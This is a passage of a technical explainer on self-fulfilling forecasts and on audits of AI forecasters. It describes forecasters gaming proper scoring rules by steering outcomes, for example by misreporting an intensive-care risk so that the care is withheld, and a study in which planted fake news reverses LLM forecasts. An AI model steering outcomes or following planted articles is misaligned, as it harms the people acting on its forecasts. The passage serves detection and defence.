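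|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| 0.2 | 0.367 | 0.393 | 0.239 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.240 |
| −0.5 | 0.425 | 0.388 | 0.239 |

With self-negating feedback, the forecaster slightly overstates the probability to push it down. In every case with feedback, some departure from the fixed point increases the forecaster's reward. If the forecaster moves a small distance δ away, the penalty for inaccuracy grows only with δ², while the unpredictability of the outcome changes roughly in proportion to δ. The exception is a fixed point of exactly 0.5, where unpredictability is already at its peak and small moves barely change it.

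*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it, so no forecast can match the resulting risk. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70 per cent, the closest to 90 that does not trigger extra care. Its expected squared error is 0.13, and 90 per cent of these patients die. A forecast of 71 per cent would reduce deaths to 20 per cent, but its expected squared error would be about 0.42.

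In the bank-run example, forecasts of about 1 per cent and about 99 per cent tie for the best expected Brier score. About 5 per cent of banks suffer runs after the lower forecast and about 95 per cent after the higher one, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the safer outcome.

### How far the best-scoring forecast can stray

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. For any such rule and any fixed point short of certainty, there is a response function with a slope below 1 that makes some other forecast score better. Under mild conditions, if a smooth response function is drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at the edge of the possible range.

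They also calculated an upper limit on how far the best-scoring forecast can miss. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the miss is at most the steepest slope of the response times the distance between the forecast and 0.5. If the slope never exceeds 0.2, the forecast cannot miss by more than 10 percentage points. In simulations of 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

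For yes-or-no events, a different proper scoring rule can reduce the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the probability it brings about. The designer can make this gap as small as desired if they know a limit on how steeply the outcome's probability changes with the forecast. But under such a rule, the penalty for a given error varies greatly with the probability being forecast. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for a small error near 67 per cent and a few cents for the same error near 50 per cent, and an AI system trained this way might learn little about probabilities near 50 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that can make the gap this small has the same drawback. With three possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

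Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reached a similar conclusion for two ways a forecast can change the probability of a yes-or-no event. Under "drift", the probability moves towards the forecast, as in the example with 0.2 + 0.5p. Under "reversion", an extreme forecast moves the probability towards 50 per cent, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems certain. In both cases, no strictly proper rule makes honest reporting the best strategy unless the original probability is 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Forecasters exaggerate under drift and hedge towards 50 per cent under reversion.

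Chan also considered fining the forecaster when an audit finds a false report. In the example, an expected fine equal to the squared distance between the forecast and 0.4 raises the best-scoring forecast from 0 to 0.35, and a fine four times as large raises it to 0.3875. No finite fine of this kind raises it to 0.4 while the accuracy reward remains. Replacing that reward with a fixed salary and keeping the fine makes honesty optimal. However, the auditor would need to know something about the true probability, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a fine on an algorithm.

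Repeated retraining can still settle at a fixed point, because each round fits the model to the existing outcomes and doesn't reward it for changing them. Prediction markets also come close to a fixed point if each trader is too small to move the price much.

### Rewarding only forecasts that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed separating an oracle's reward from its influence on the outcome. In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Their design hides the oracle's answer from everyone on a small, random share of occasions, and an automatic program later scores it against the outcome. Otherwise, people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. Since a hidden answer can't change the outcome, a proper scoring rule again makes honesty the oracle's best strategy.

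They tested this design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the forecast, a hidden forecast of 6 is correct, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The published forecast that would come true is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. The design therefore produces projections of what would happen if nobody saw them, rather than forecasts of what will happen once they are published.

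Such a projection is useful for a flood warning but less useful to a driver who wants to know how long a trip will take. The design also requires a scoring program that the oracle can't manipulate. When an answer is hidden, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict the effects of the second one's answer. The design doesn't work at all for some questions. If doctors try a treatment only when the oracle recommends it, they won't try it when the answer is hidden, so those cases provide no evidence about whether the treatment works.

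Hiding answers also leaves people without forecasts they may need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only inside the model the oracle uses for planning. Users then receive every forecast, but the forecasts depend on how well that model represents the world.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises a more basic objection, that the right reward may not produce the right system. According to the essay, an oracle that ignores its own influence is unlikely to arise by default, and nobody yet knows how to structure training to make one more likely. The safety of hidden answers also depends on how the oracle represents the imagined situation and how several oracles interact.

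### Separate forecasts for each action

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take. Boeken and colleagues show that this removes the feedback if the forecast affects the outcome only through the chosen action, and if nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. For the intensive care patients, the correct forecasts are a 90 per cent risk of death without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it, whatever the forecaster says.

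The forecaster can still gain by influencing the choice of action. If it reports the correct pair, the unit gives extra care, and the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely reports a 95 per cent risk with extra care, the unit withholds that care, 90 per cent of the patients die as predicted, and the expected error falls to 0.09. The false 95 per cent is never tested, because no patient receives the extra care. Boeken and colleagues give a traffic version, in which a forecaster invents a severe jam on a road where traffic is hard to predict, so that drivers take a road where it is easier to predict. They prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general.

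One of their remedies is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out. Suppose it earns 1 for each survivor, plus an accuracy bonus of 0.5 × (1 − squared error) for its forecast about the chosen action. Honest forecasts earn an average of 0.8 + 0.42 = 1.22 per patient, while the lie about extra care earns only 0.1 + 0.455 = 0.555. The bonus must be too small to outweigh the difference between the actions, here 0.7 survivors per patient. The decision maker must also choose whichever action looks best given the forecasts, and be able to value every outcome beforehand. Hudson points out that people often can't specify their values this fully, and that outcomes may change those values or the decision maker's ability to report them.

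Their other remedy keeps the accuracy reward but removes the benefit of predictability. The person paying for the forecasts collects several outcomes under the same forecast and estimates the miss alone. If the event happens in a share s of n cases, the penalty is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The subtraction corrects for chance, so on average the penalty equals (m(p) − p)². With m(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, a forecast of 0 now has an average penalty of 0.04, and a forecast of 0.4 has an average penalty of zero. The method needs only two cases per action, but it can't score a one-off event such as an election. It also gives all fixed points the same average penalty, so in the bank-run example a forecast of 6 per cent would score no better than one of 94 per cent.

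### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to make two or more forecasters compete, and to reward each with its accuracy score minus the average score of the others. If a forecaster steers the unit towards a more predictable outcome, its rivals' scores rise just as much, so the gain cancels out.

Suppose two forecasters advise the intensive care unit, which uses the more favourable forecast for each action. One honestly reports that the risk with extra care is 20 per cent, and the other falsely reports 95 per cent. The unit gives extra care. The honest forecaster's expected squared error is 0.16 and the liar's is about 0.72, so the liar loses by 0.56. If both lied, either could gain 0.56 by switching to the truth.

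Hudson proved that in every equilibrium under this kind of zero-sum scoring, the decision maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth. Among symmetric scoring rules that reward honesty about whichever action the decision maker takes, only this kind can guarantee that result, so honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. In practice, one forecaster may have more information than its rivals about some actions. It could then gain by steering the decision towards those actions, where its advantage in accuracy would be larger. Two copies of the same model would have the same information, but they might also make the same mistakes.

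Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately gave the networks credit for influencing the decision. Without the zero-sum score, they became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy and results both kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it, and one version reduced it faster and more completely than removing the incentive did.

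### Do today's AI forecasters steer outcomes?

The theory describes a forecaster that finds the best-scoring report, but a trained model may not do that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that predictive models could have an incentive to make the world more predictable, or even to arrange for easier future questions. Hudson lists several ways this behaviour could arise; for example, a model might search for the report with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever models score best in use.

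Developers already train language models on proper scoring rules. The reward for the 14-billion-parameter model in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) was the negative Brier score, and the agents in *AlphaBet* (2026) also trained mainly on that score. Both projects used questions whose answers were already settled, so no forecast could earn a reward by changing an outcome.

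In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved this training to live events. Each evening, their AI agents searched the web and made forecasts, and the next evening the system used the outcomes to update the models. In one typical question, the agents forecast whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a given range, which no forecast can affect. If traders or ministries acted on AI forecasts before the outcomes were settled, similar training could reward steering them.

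Whether training rewarded a forecaster for steering the outcome would depend on how the rewards were calculated. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, report that some developers combine proper scores with group relative policy optimization, which generates several answers to the same question and rewards each according to how it compares with the group. If all the answers face the same outcome, making that outcome more predictable raises all their scores, so much of the gain cancels out, as in Hudson's scheme.

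No published experiment appears to test whether a language-model forecaster learns to steer outcomes through its forecasts. In a related study, *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) told GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro about the theory that market forecasts and prices influence each other, then asked them to forecast past booms and crashes. The study measured whether the theory improved their accuracy, but it could not test steering because their forecasts could not move historical prices.

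The best experimental evidence comes from much simpler systems. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) designed a task in which a deliberately bad forecast made later outcomes easier to predict. Learners with ordinary training almost never exploited this, but large populations often did when the researchers added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best.

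In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommendations more accurate but also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. The researchers tried moving learners between separate copies of the environment so they would not benefit from their own earlier influence. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tasks but did not work well in the news simulation. A company that deploys many forecasters and keeps those with the best records would apply a similar kind of selection, whether or not it meant to.

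### Why steering is harder to detect than tampering

If the model has learned to steer the outcome, rerunning the forecast with a clean copy of the model gives the same number, so f − f₀ is zero. The model file is the approved one, nobody has altered the inputs, and the logs match the published figure, so checking these doesn't reveal the steering either.

The usual accuracy score can't detect steering either, because steering improves it. A calibration check would expose a forecaster that reports 0 for events that happen 20 per cent of the time, but the error is much smaller when feedback is weaker. When b is 0.2 and the fixed point is 0.4, the best-scoring forecast is off by only 2.7 percentage points, and an auditor would need about 2,600 outcomes to detect the error. A forecaster that can choose between several fixed points, as in the bank run, can steer without any calibration error.

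Comparing the forecasts with those of another system gives limited evidence of steering. A system trained with the same reward might steer in the same direction, and one trained differently might produce different forecasts for reasons unrelated to steering. Training records can show whether the forecaster earned rewards for outcomes that its forecasts could influence. To find out whether it steered those outcomes, an auditor has to know what would have happened under a different forecast, which usually takes an experiment that varies or withholds the forecasts.

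## Tests that randomise or withhold the forecast

In a lender's records, 20 per cent of borrowers with high risk scores might have defaulted, compared with 8 per cent of those with low scores. The model may have identified people who were going to default anyway. Or the two groups may have been equally reliable to begin with, and the higher interest rates that came with high scores may have pushed some borrowers into default. More records of the same kind won't distinguish between these explanations.

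Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved that this problem affects any model that always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, unless the analyst can assume something more about how outcomes arise. Everyone with the same income and payment history gets the same score, so the data never include two such people with different scores. A formula that explains defaults by income and payment history alone therefore fits the data just as well as one that attributes some defaults to the score.

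An intervention test avoids this by setting the forecast at random. If a coin toss decides which applicants get a high score, the two groups will have similar incomes and histories, apart from chance differences. If their default rates differ by more than chance would explain, the score caused the difference.

### A coin toss and two tables

In July 2026, Gower-Winter and Krempl set out a simple version of this test for yes-or-no predictions. They intend it for organisations that are still collecting data and have not yet deployed a model. It has four steps:

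1. For each case, toss a fair coin and assign the prediction "yes" or "no", ignoring everything known about the case.
2. Let people act on the prediction, and record whether the event happens.
3. Make one table of outcomes for the "yes" group and another for the "no" group.
4. Use a chi-squared test to check whether the tables differ by more than chance allows.

Suppose the event happens in 20 per cent of cases after a "no" and 30 per cent after a "yes", and each group has 144 cases. On average there are 28.8 events in one group and 43.2 in the other. If the prediction had no effect, both groups would be expected to have 36 events and 108 non-events. The test squares the gap between each actual and expected count, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

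7.2²/36 + 7.2²/36 + 7.2²/108 + 7.2²/108 = 3.84

The cut-off is 3.841, which chance alone exceeds one time in twenty. Gower-Winter and Krempl get their sample-size formula by setting this average result equal to the cut-off. If s is the sum of the two outcome rates and d is the difference between them, the number of cases per group is

N = 3.841 × (2s − s²) ÷ (2d²)

For rates of 0.20 and 0.30, this gives about 144. For rates of 0.20 and 0.21, it gives about 12,500.

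The paper presents N as the minimum for reliable detection, but it is too low for that. When the average result is right at the cut-off, about half of all results fall below it, so the test misses a real effect about half the time. To catch the effect four times in five, the standard used earlier for outcome checks, the tester needs about twice as many cases. (The cut-off of 3.841 is 1.96 squared, and 80 per cent power requires 2.8 squared instead.)

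| Outcome rate after "no" and "yes" | Feedback strength b | Cases per group from the formula | Cases per group for 80 per cent power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.50 | 0.30 | 19 | 40 |
| 0.20 and 0.30 | 0.10 | 144 | 294 |
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.05 | 536 | 1,095 |
| 0.20 and 0.21 | 0.01 | 12,500 | 25,600 |

The difference between the rates equals b here because the prediction moves all the way from 0 to 1.

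Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for pairs of rates that are too close to tell apart with the available cases. With 1,000 cases per group and one rate at 0.20, the region covers any second rate between about 0.166 and 0.236.

They found no dataset made for studying this kind of feedback, so they used one from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended clothes at random on its pages. They treated the position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a detectable effect on clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. Because the men's effect was small and clicks were rare, tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only 52 per cent of the time. A position on a page isn't really a forecast, so the results show how the statistical methods perform on real data but provide little evidence about how people respond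 to predictions.

The simple test also assumes that the prediction affects everyone in roughly the same way. If a high score helps half the patients and harms the other half equally, the tables will match and the test will miss the effect. The test can therefore provide evidence of feedback but can't rule it out. Late or wrongly recorded outcomes can cause false alarms or hide real feedback. An operator who repeats the test every month also needs a stricter cut-off, because twenty tests at the usual 5 per cent level have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

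### Measuring feedback to correct an outcome check

An auditor who suspects tampering needs to know how strong the feedback is, and can estimate it without replacing forecasts entirely. The operator can randomly raise some forecasts and lower others by a small amount. The difference in average outcomes between the two groups, divided by the difference in their forecasts, is an estimate of b. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests small changes of this kind for estimating how a policy affects the data, such as charging slightly different prices in different local markets.

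In the earlier example with a fixed point of 100, b was 0.8, and tampering that added 10 to the forecast left an average error of only −2. An auditor who knows b can divide the size of the error by 1 − b to recover the 10. But b is uncertain. If single outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 10 and the operator moves forecasts up or down by 5, it takes about 1,600 forecasts to estimate b to within 0.1. Even then, an estimate of 0.8 would mean the true value could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, so an error of −2 would imply tampering between about 7 and 20. Moving the forecasts by only 2.5 would disturb people less but require four times as many forecasts.

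As with any outcome check, the corrected figure equals the size of the manipulation only if the untampered system would have published the fixed point. Small changes to the forecast also show only how the outcome responds to forecasts near the current one. In the bank-run example, varying the forecast slightly around 94 per cent would not reveal the other stable forecast at 6 per cent.

### Predicting from past predictions

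Existing records sometimes contain enough variation to make an experiment unnecessary. In the approach that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call "predicting from predictions", an analyst trains a second model on past cases, with the published prediction as one of its inputs. The analyst then changes that input to estimate what would have happened under a different prediction. The organisation must have stored its predictions, and at least one of these conditions must hold:

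- The predictions included some randomness, such as noise that the organisation added to protect people's privacy.
- The prediction depends on the inputs in a more complicated way than the outcome does. If the direct effect of debt on defaults is a straight line, but the score also uses the square of debt, any trace of that square in the defaults must have come through the score.
- The predictions come in steps, such as "approve" and "refuse". Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical, so a jump in outcomes there is an effect of the decision.

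Without randomness, the analyst must also assume that the effect of the prediction adds to the effects of the inputs. The method also assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, so it doesn't apply to traffic jams or bank runs.

The researchers tested the approach on American census data with simulated feedback. When any of the three conditions held, the second model predicted outcomes under a new set of predictions about as well as a model trained on those outcomes, and even a little noise was enough. When none held, including the old predictions made the results worse. An auditor therefore needs to establish that at least one condition holds before trusting the method.

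### Telling the model's effects from other drift

Predictions can also change which cases arrive later. A spam filter, for example, leads spammers to rewrite their messages. Any change in incoming data over time is called drift, and much of it is not caused by the model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to distinguish drift caused by a model's predictions from other drift.

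The operator picks one input, such as the length of a message, and divides its range into blocks. Every case in one block gets the prediction "yes", every case in the next gets "no", and so on across the range. The operator swaps the predictions each time a set number of cases has passed. Between swaps, the operator compares the earliest cases with the latest to see which kinds have become more common. If "yes" attracts more cases of a certain kind, their share should grow when their block has that prediction, whereas drift from other causes should not follow the swaps.

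In simulations with 100,000 cases each, the method usually detected feedback unless the feedback was very weak or the intervals were too short. Sudden drift from other causes had little effect on its performance unless the drift occurred more often than the swaps. The false alarm rate was between 0 and 20 per cent, which is high for a test with a nominal threshold of 1 per cent. The method detected no simulated feedback, however strong, in credit card data where only 0.17 per cent of cases belonged to the rarer class.

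A standard drift detector that monitors for rising errors failed to detect the feedback every time, because self-fulfilling predictions don't necessarily increase errors and can reduce them. Another standard detector, which monitors the inputs, often found the drift but couldn't identify its source. Gower-Winter and colleagues also found that the checkerboard works best before a model is widely used. Once the model and the people it affects have settled into a stable state, the incoming data stop changing, so a late audit may find no drift even though the model caused that state.

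### Holdouts

An operator can also withhold some forecasts instead of changing them. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, use the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors use a risk score to decide which women should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. If a hospital later retrains the score on all its patients, women with high scores will look safer than they were, because many took aspirin. The new score could be dangerously low for similar women.

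The proposed solution is a holdout, a random group of women who receive normal care without the score. The hospital trains the next version on their data. Women who had a score but no aspirin can't replace this group, because doctors chose not to treat them, often for reasons related to their risk.

A larger holdout makes the next score more accurate but leaves more women without one in the meantime. If the holdout contains n of N patients, the total cost is

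k₁·n + k₂(n)·(N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score came from n held-out cases. If each extra case improves the score by less than the one before, and a good score is better than none, there is a best size between the extremes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that, under further assumptions, the cost of imperfect scores can grow as slowly as N^(2/3). A population eight times as large then has only four times the cost. Without a holdout, the cost grows at least in proportion to the population.

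For a tampering audit, the system should still calculate and store the scores it hides from doctors. At the radiotherapy centre, someone lowered the predicted survival of patients with fast-growing tumours from 50 to 30 per cent, and survival then fell to match the false score. If doctors had treated some of these patients as they did before, without seeing the score, about half of those patients would have survived, 20 percentage points more than the score predicted. That gap is the full size of the manipulation, and an auditor could detect it with only about 50 held-out patients.

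This works because the score projected survival under the centre's usual care. But an honest forecast that allows for people's reactions could be badly wrong in a holdout, where nobody reacts. The operator should choose the held-out cases at random after the system has fixed its forecasts. Otherwise, an attacker who knows which cases the auditor will check can manipulate only the others. The proposal to reward AI oracles only for unread answers relies on the same secrecy.

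### Monitoring when forecasts trigger treatment

Many hospitals have no holdout, so they may try to monitor a model using patients whom doctors left untreated. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, explain why this can mislead. Untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks, and the mix of risks among them changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. An overall measure such as the AUC can therefore change even when the model predicts as well as before.

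Their solution is to compare patients with the same predicted risk over time. This is valid if, among such patients, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. It can also be valid if doctors act on information missing from the records, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Such a bias distorts the estimated risk among untreated patients but cancels out when estimates from different times are compared.

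The monitoring procedure is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until the total is too large to be chance. In a simplified example, untreated patients with a certain prediction have had a 20 per cent risk of a bad outcome. Each new patient who has that outcome adds 0.8 to the total, and each one who doesn't subtracts 0.2. While the risk stays at 20 per cent, the total wanders around zero. If the risk rises to 30 per cent, the total climbs by an average of 0.1 per patient, reaching about 10 after a hundred. Since nobody knows when a change might have begun, the procedure calculates a total from every possible starting point and keeps the largest. It raises an alarm when that total passes a limit based on simulations in which nothing changes.

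Over-trust in a forecast can delay detection. In one simulation, doctors treated almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent and almost nobody below it. When the true risk changed mainly among high-risk patients, detection took much longer than when doctors ignored the model, because few of those patients were left untreated. When the change affected low-risk patients just as much, trust made little difference. Tampering aimed at high-risk patients would therefore be hardest to detect in the hospitals that follow the model most closely.

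Feng and colleagues also applied the procedure to records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, then simulated monitoring it on records from the following months. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020, although the total had started rising in May. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and how healthy they were, and the department had also changed its use of anti-nausea drugs. The alarm could not show which of these changes was responsible, and tampering with the model would have produced much the same alarm. No doctor had used the model's predictions, so this case tested the detection of change but not how well the method works under feedback.

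When the researchers retrained the model after every ten patients, they got no alarm in a shorter monitoring period that began in October 2020. Their simulations showed that retraining delays alarms, since the model may adapt before enough evidence accumulates. An auditor should therefore also keep monitoring a frozen copy of the original model.

Randomising treatment doesn't always speed up detection. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated six ways of monitoring a hospital readmission model, half of them with randomised follow-up appointments. Randomising helped when the model got worse at predicting results for the option doctors seldom chose, because more patients then received that option. It slowed detection when the model got worse at predicting results for the option doctors usually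 chose. A simple accuracy check that ignored the effects of treatment was sometimes the fastest method and sometimes among the slowest.

### Tampering that these tests miss

An intervention test measures how people respond to forecasts, whoever produced them, so it can't detect a backdoor in the model. A holdout could detect one, but only if it includes cases with the trigger. If an attacker activates the backdoor for a single forecast, a random holdout of 1 per cent of cases has a 1 per cent chance of including it. If the trigger appears in one case in a thousand, a holdout of 2,000 patients will still contain only about two such cases, too few to stand out among ordinary errors.

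None of these tests can establish intent, because an outdated model and a tampered one can be the same distance from the fixed point. They are more informative about a forecaster that has learned to steer outcomes. If an auditor finds by experiment that a forecast of 40 per cent would be accurate if published, but the system keeps publishing 0 and scores better for it, the auditor has good evidence that the system's reward is distorting its forecasts.

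### The cost of random and withheld forecasts

In the earlier heart-attack example, preventive treatment halved a 30 per cent risk. To show with 80 per cent power that the scores make this difference, a hospital would need about 122 high-risk patients whose doctors see the scores and 122 whose doctors don't. About 18 people in the second group would have heart attacks that treatment would have prevented. Allowing those heart attacks is unacceptable if doctors already know that the score helps.

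But hospitals often don't know this, and some accurate models do harm. In the radiotherapy example, patients without scores would be better off, because they would keep a treatment that was helping them. The case for a holdout is therefore strongest when a model is new, for the same reason that doctors test new drugs in randomised trials. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that without a holdout, inaccurate scores can affect every patient instead of a few. They accept that in some settings every patient must have a score, and consider holdouts easier to justify for problems such as tooth decay, where normal care is often adequate.

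Random scores are harder to defend than withheld ones, because they give doctors information that the tester knows is worthless. A doctor who believed a random prediction of death might stop treating a patient who could have lived. In lending, random scores would lead to random interest rates, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say current regulation prevents. Small random changes within the forecaster's range of uncertainty are easier to justify. If a model's estimates run from 40 to 45 per cent, the tester can honestly report either figure.

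Public warnings are also hard to randomise because a broadcast reaches everyone. A flood service can't hide a warning from a random half of a valley, so it would have to withhold warnings from whole areas or on whole days. At three floods a year, it would take more than eighty years to collect even the 244 cases in the heart-attack example, and people could drown when warnings were withheld. A deliberate false alarm would be less dangerous at first but could lead people to ignore the next real warning.

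Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be wrong to deploy a model when such tests are too costly or unethical and no other method can detect the feedback. That rule is reasonable for a new lending score, which a bank can do without, but too strict for flood warnings, which can save lives even if nobody measures how strongly people respond to them.

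## Checks that do not wait for outcomes

Feedback begins when people act on a forecast. If an auditor examines the data, the sources or the model before that point, the strength of the feedback does not affect the result. Such checks also suit forecasts that nobody can safely withhold, such as flood warnings.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing data and sources | Records that someone changed after collection | Records that were false from the start | Original records and logs |
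| Comparing forecasters | A forecast that the others do not share | An error they all share | The other forecasts, and what each forecaster read |
| Testing the rules of probability | One altered number among related ones | A false set of forecasts that fit together | Permission to ask the system extra questions |
| Searching for backdoors | Familiar kinds of hidden behaviour | Some carefully built backdoors | The model, and usually its training data |
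| Rebuilding the model | Tampering with the training or the model file | False training data | Data, training code and computing power |

### Tracing data and sources

Data provenance is the record of where data came from and who has changed them. A sensor can give each reading a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If someone alters the reading on its way to the model, the signature no longer matches. But checking signatures won't detect a driver's report of a traffic jam that doesn't exist, because the false report arrives unaltered.

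AI systems that read the news have the same problem. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured how much a single invented article can change a forecast. Lu and Zhang had tested planted articles on small open models. Zhang and Stadie used five recent models from five companies. They also rebuilt two leading ForecastBench systems, the AIA Forecaster from the investment firm Bridgewater and xAI's Grok system, from published descriptions.

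The researchers asked 183 questions about stocks and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. For each question, a language model wrote one false news report supporting a direction they had fixed in advance. This imitated an attacker who knows the question but nothing about the system that will answer it.

The researchers first placed the false report directly among the articles the model read. Among forecasts that had pointed the other way, 82 per cent of those about stocks and 74 per cent of those on prediction-market questions switched to the attacker's side. Chance explains only a small part of this, since 17 per cent of the opposing stock forecasts switched when the researchers reran them without the false report. A genuine new article in the same position also had a smaller effect, changing 22 per cent of stock decisions, compared with 64 per cent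 for the fabricated one. Sports forecasts switched least often, at 51 per cent, and political ones most often, at 88 per cent.

The researchers then left the report in the news archive for the systems to find. On the stock questions, a forecaster that searched only once read it in 17 per cent of runs, while the two rebuilt systems retrieved it in 88 and 90 per cent. Their many agents search from different angles, which helps them forecast well but also leads them to the planted report. The report reversed 33 per cent of the AIA system's stock forecasts that had opposed it, and 41 per cent of the Grok system's. On political questions, it reversed 63 and 74 per cent. The archives held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages each, so the systems might find a planted report less reliably on the open web.

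Average accuracy barely changed. The simpler forecasters predicted the stock's direction correctly 52 per cent of the time with the false report and 48 per cent without it. But the report cut their accuracy from 50 to 15 per cent when the attacker's direction was wrong, and raised it from 46 to 86 per cent when that direction was right. The two effects cancelled out because the attacker was right about half the time. An outcome check would therefore have missed the attack, even though the forecasts could not affect these outcomes. The cancellation depends on the stock forecasts already being close to coin tosses. A forecaster that is normally right 80 per cent of the time would lose accuracy if it followed an attacker who is right half the time.

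### Filtering out false articles

Models are poor at telling invented news from real news when both describe events after the models' training ended. Zhang and Stadie showed four models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98 per cent of the fabricated passages but also 46 per cent of the genuine ones. If one passage in a hundred were fabricated, a filter with these error rates would probably catch it but would also flag about 46 genuine ones.

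Zhang and Stadie tested two published defences. The first drops every passage that the model judges to be fabricated. The second splits the archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each and takes the median, so that one false article can affect only one of the eight forecasts. Each defence stopped most of the effect of a single false article, but attackers could adapt to either one. When both defences were used together against four planted articles, about 10 per cent of opposing forecasts switched, roughly as many as in an ordinary rerun. With sixteen planted articles, 18 per cent switched.

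Even when nobody was attacking, the combination changed 29 per cent of decisions, compared with 9 per cent for a plain rerun, and discarded 39 per cent of the genuine passages. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62 to 76 per cent. Each forecast took 48 calls to a language model, while the simplest forecaster needs one. An organisation can split an archive into parts only if it controls that archive, so systems that search the open web can use only the filter.

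The models' written reasoning was more useful for an audit than their verdicts on single passages. In 95 per cent of the simpler forecasters' attacked forecasts, the stated reason was the invented event, and only 6 per cent expressed doubt about it. An auditor could use the reasoning to see which article to check, and then ask the company it described. The AIA system's supervisor, a model that reviews the other agents' work, flagged the event in 29 per cent of attacked runs as having only one source or being missing from other coverage. But it could replace the agents' average only when its confidence was high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. Zhang and Stadie suggest giving less weight to events with a single source, but they have not tested such a rule.

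### When forecasters agree

An auditor can also compare a suspicious forecast with those of other forecasters. Suppose each of five forecasters has a 10 per cent chance of having been manipulated. If the five are independent, the chance that at least three have been manipulated is under 1 per cent, but if all five depend on one source that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all five are wrong is 10 per cent.

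Using models from different companies does not make forecasts independent. In Zhang and Stadie's stock questions, each of the five models switched between 75 and 97 per cent of its opposing forecasts, because all had received the same article. Averaging within one system also added little protection. When every agent in the AIA system received the planted article, 39 per cent of the individual agents' decisions and 34 per cent of the final forecasts changed.

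Forecasters also read each other's numbers, and copying them hides tampering in the same way as self-fulfilling feedback. Suppose someone raises one lender's estimate of an applicant's default risk from 8 to 20 per cent. A second lender's model would estimate 8 per cent on its own, but it gives half the weight to the first lender's score. Its estimate is then 14 per cent, and the auditor sees a gap of 6 points instead of 12. If the second model gives weight w to the published number, the gap is (1 − w) times the manipulation.

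Independent forecasters can also agree with a manipulated forecast because its publication has made the predicted outcome more likely. If a newspaper announces a 94 per cent risk of a bank run and frightens depositors, an honest rival will then forecast a run too. The auditor therefore needs to collect the other forecasts before publication and record which sources each forecaster used. Disagreement is then a reason to investigate, though honest forecasters with different information also disagree.

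### Forecasts that break the rules of probability

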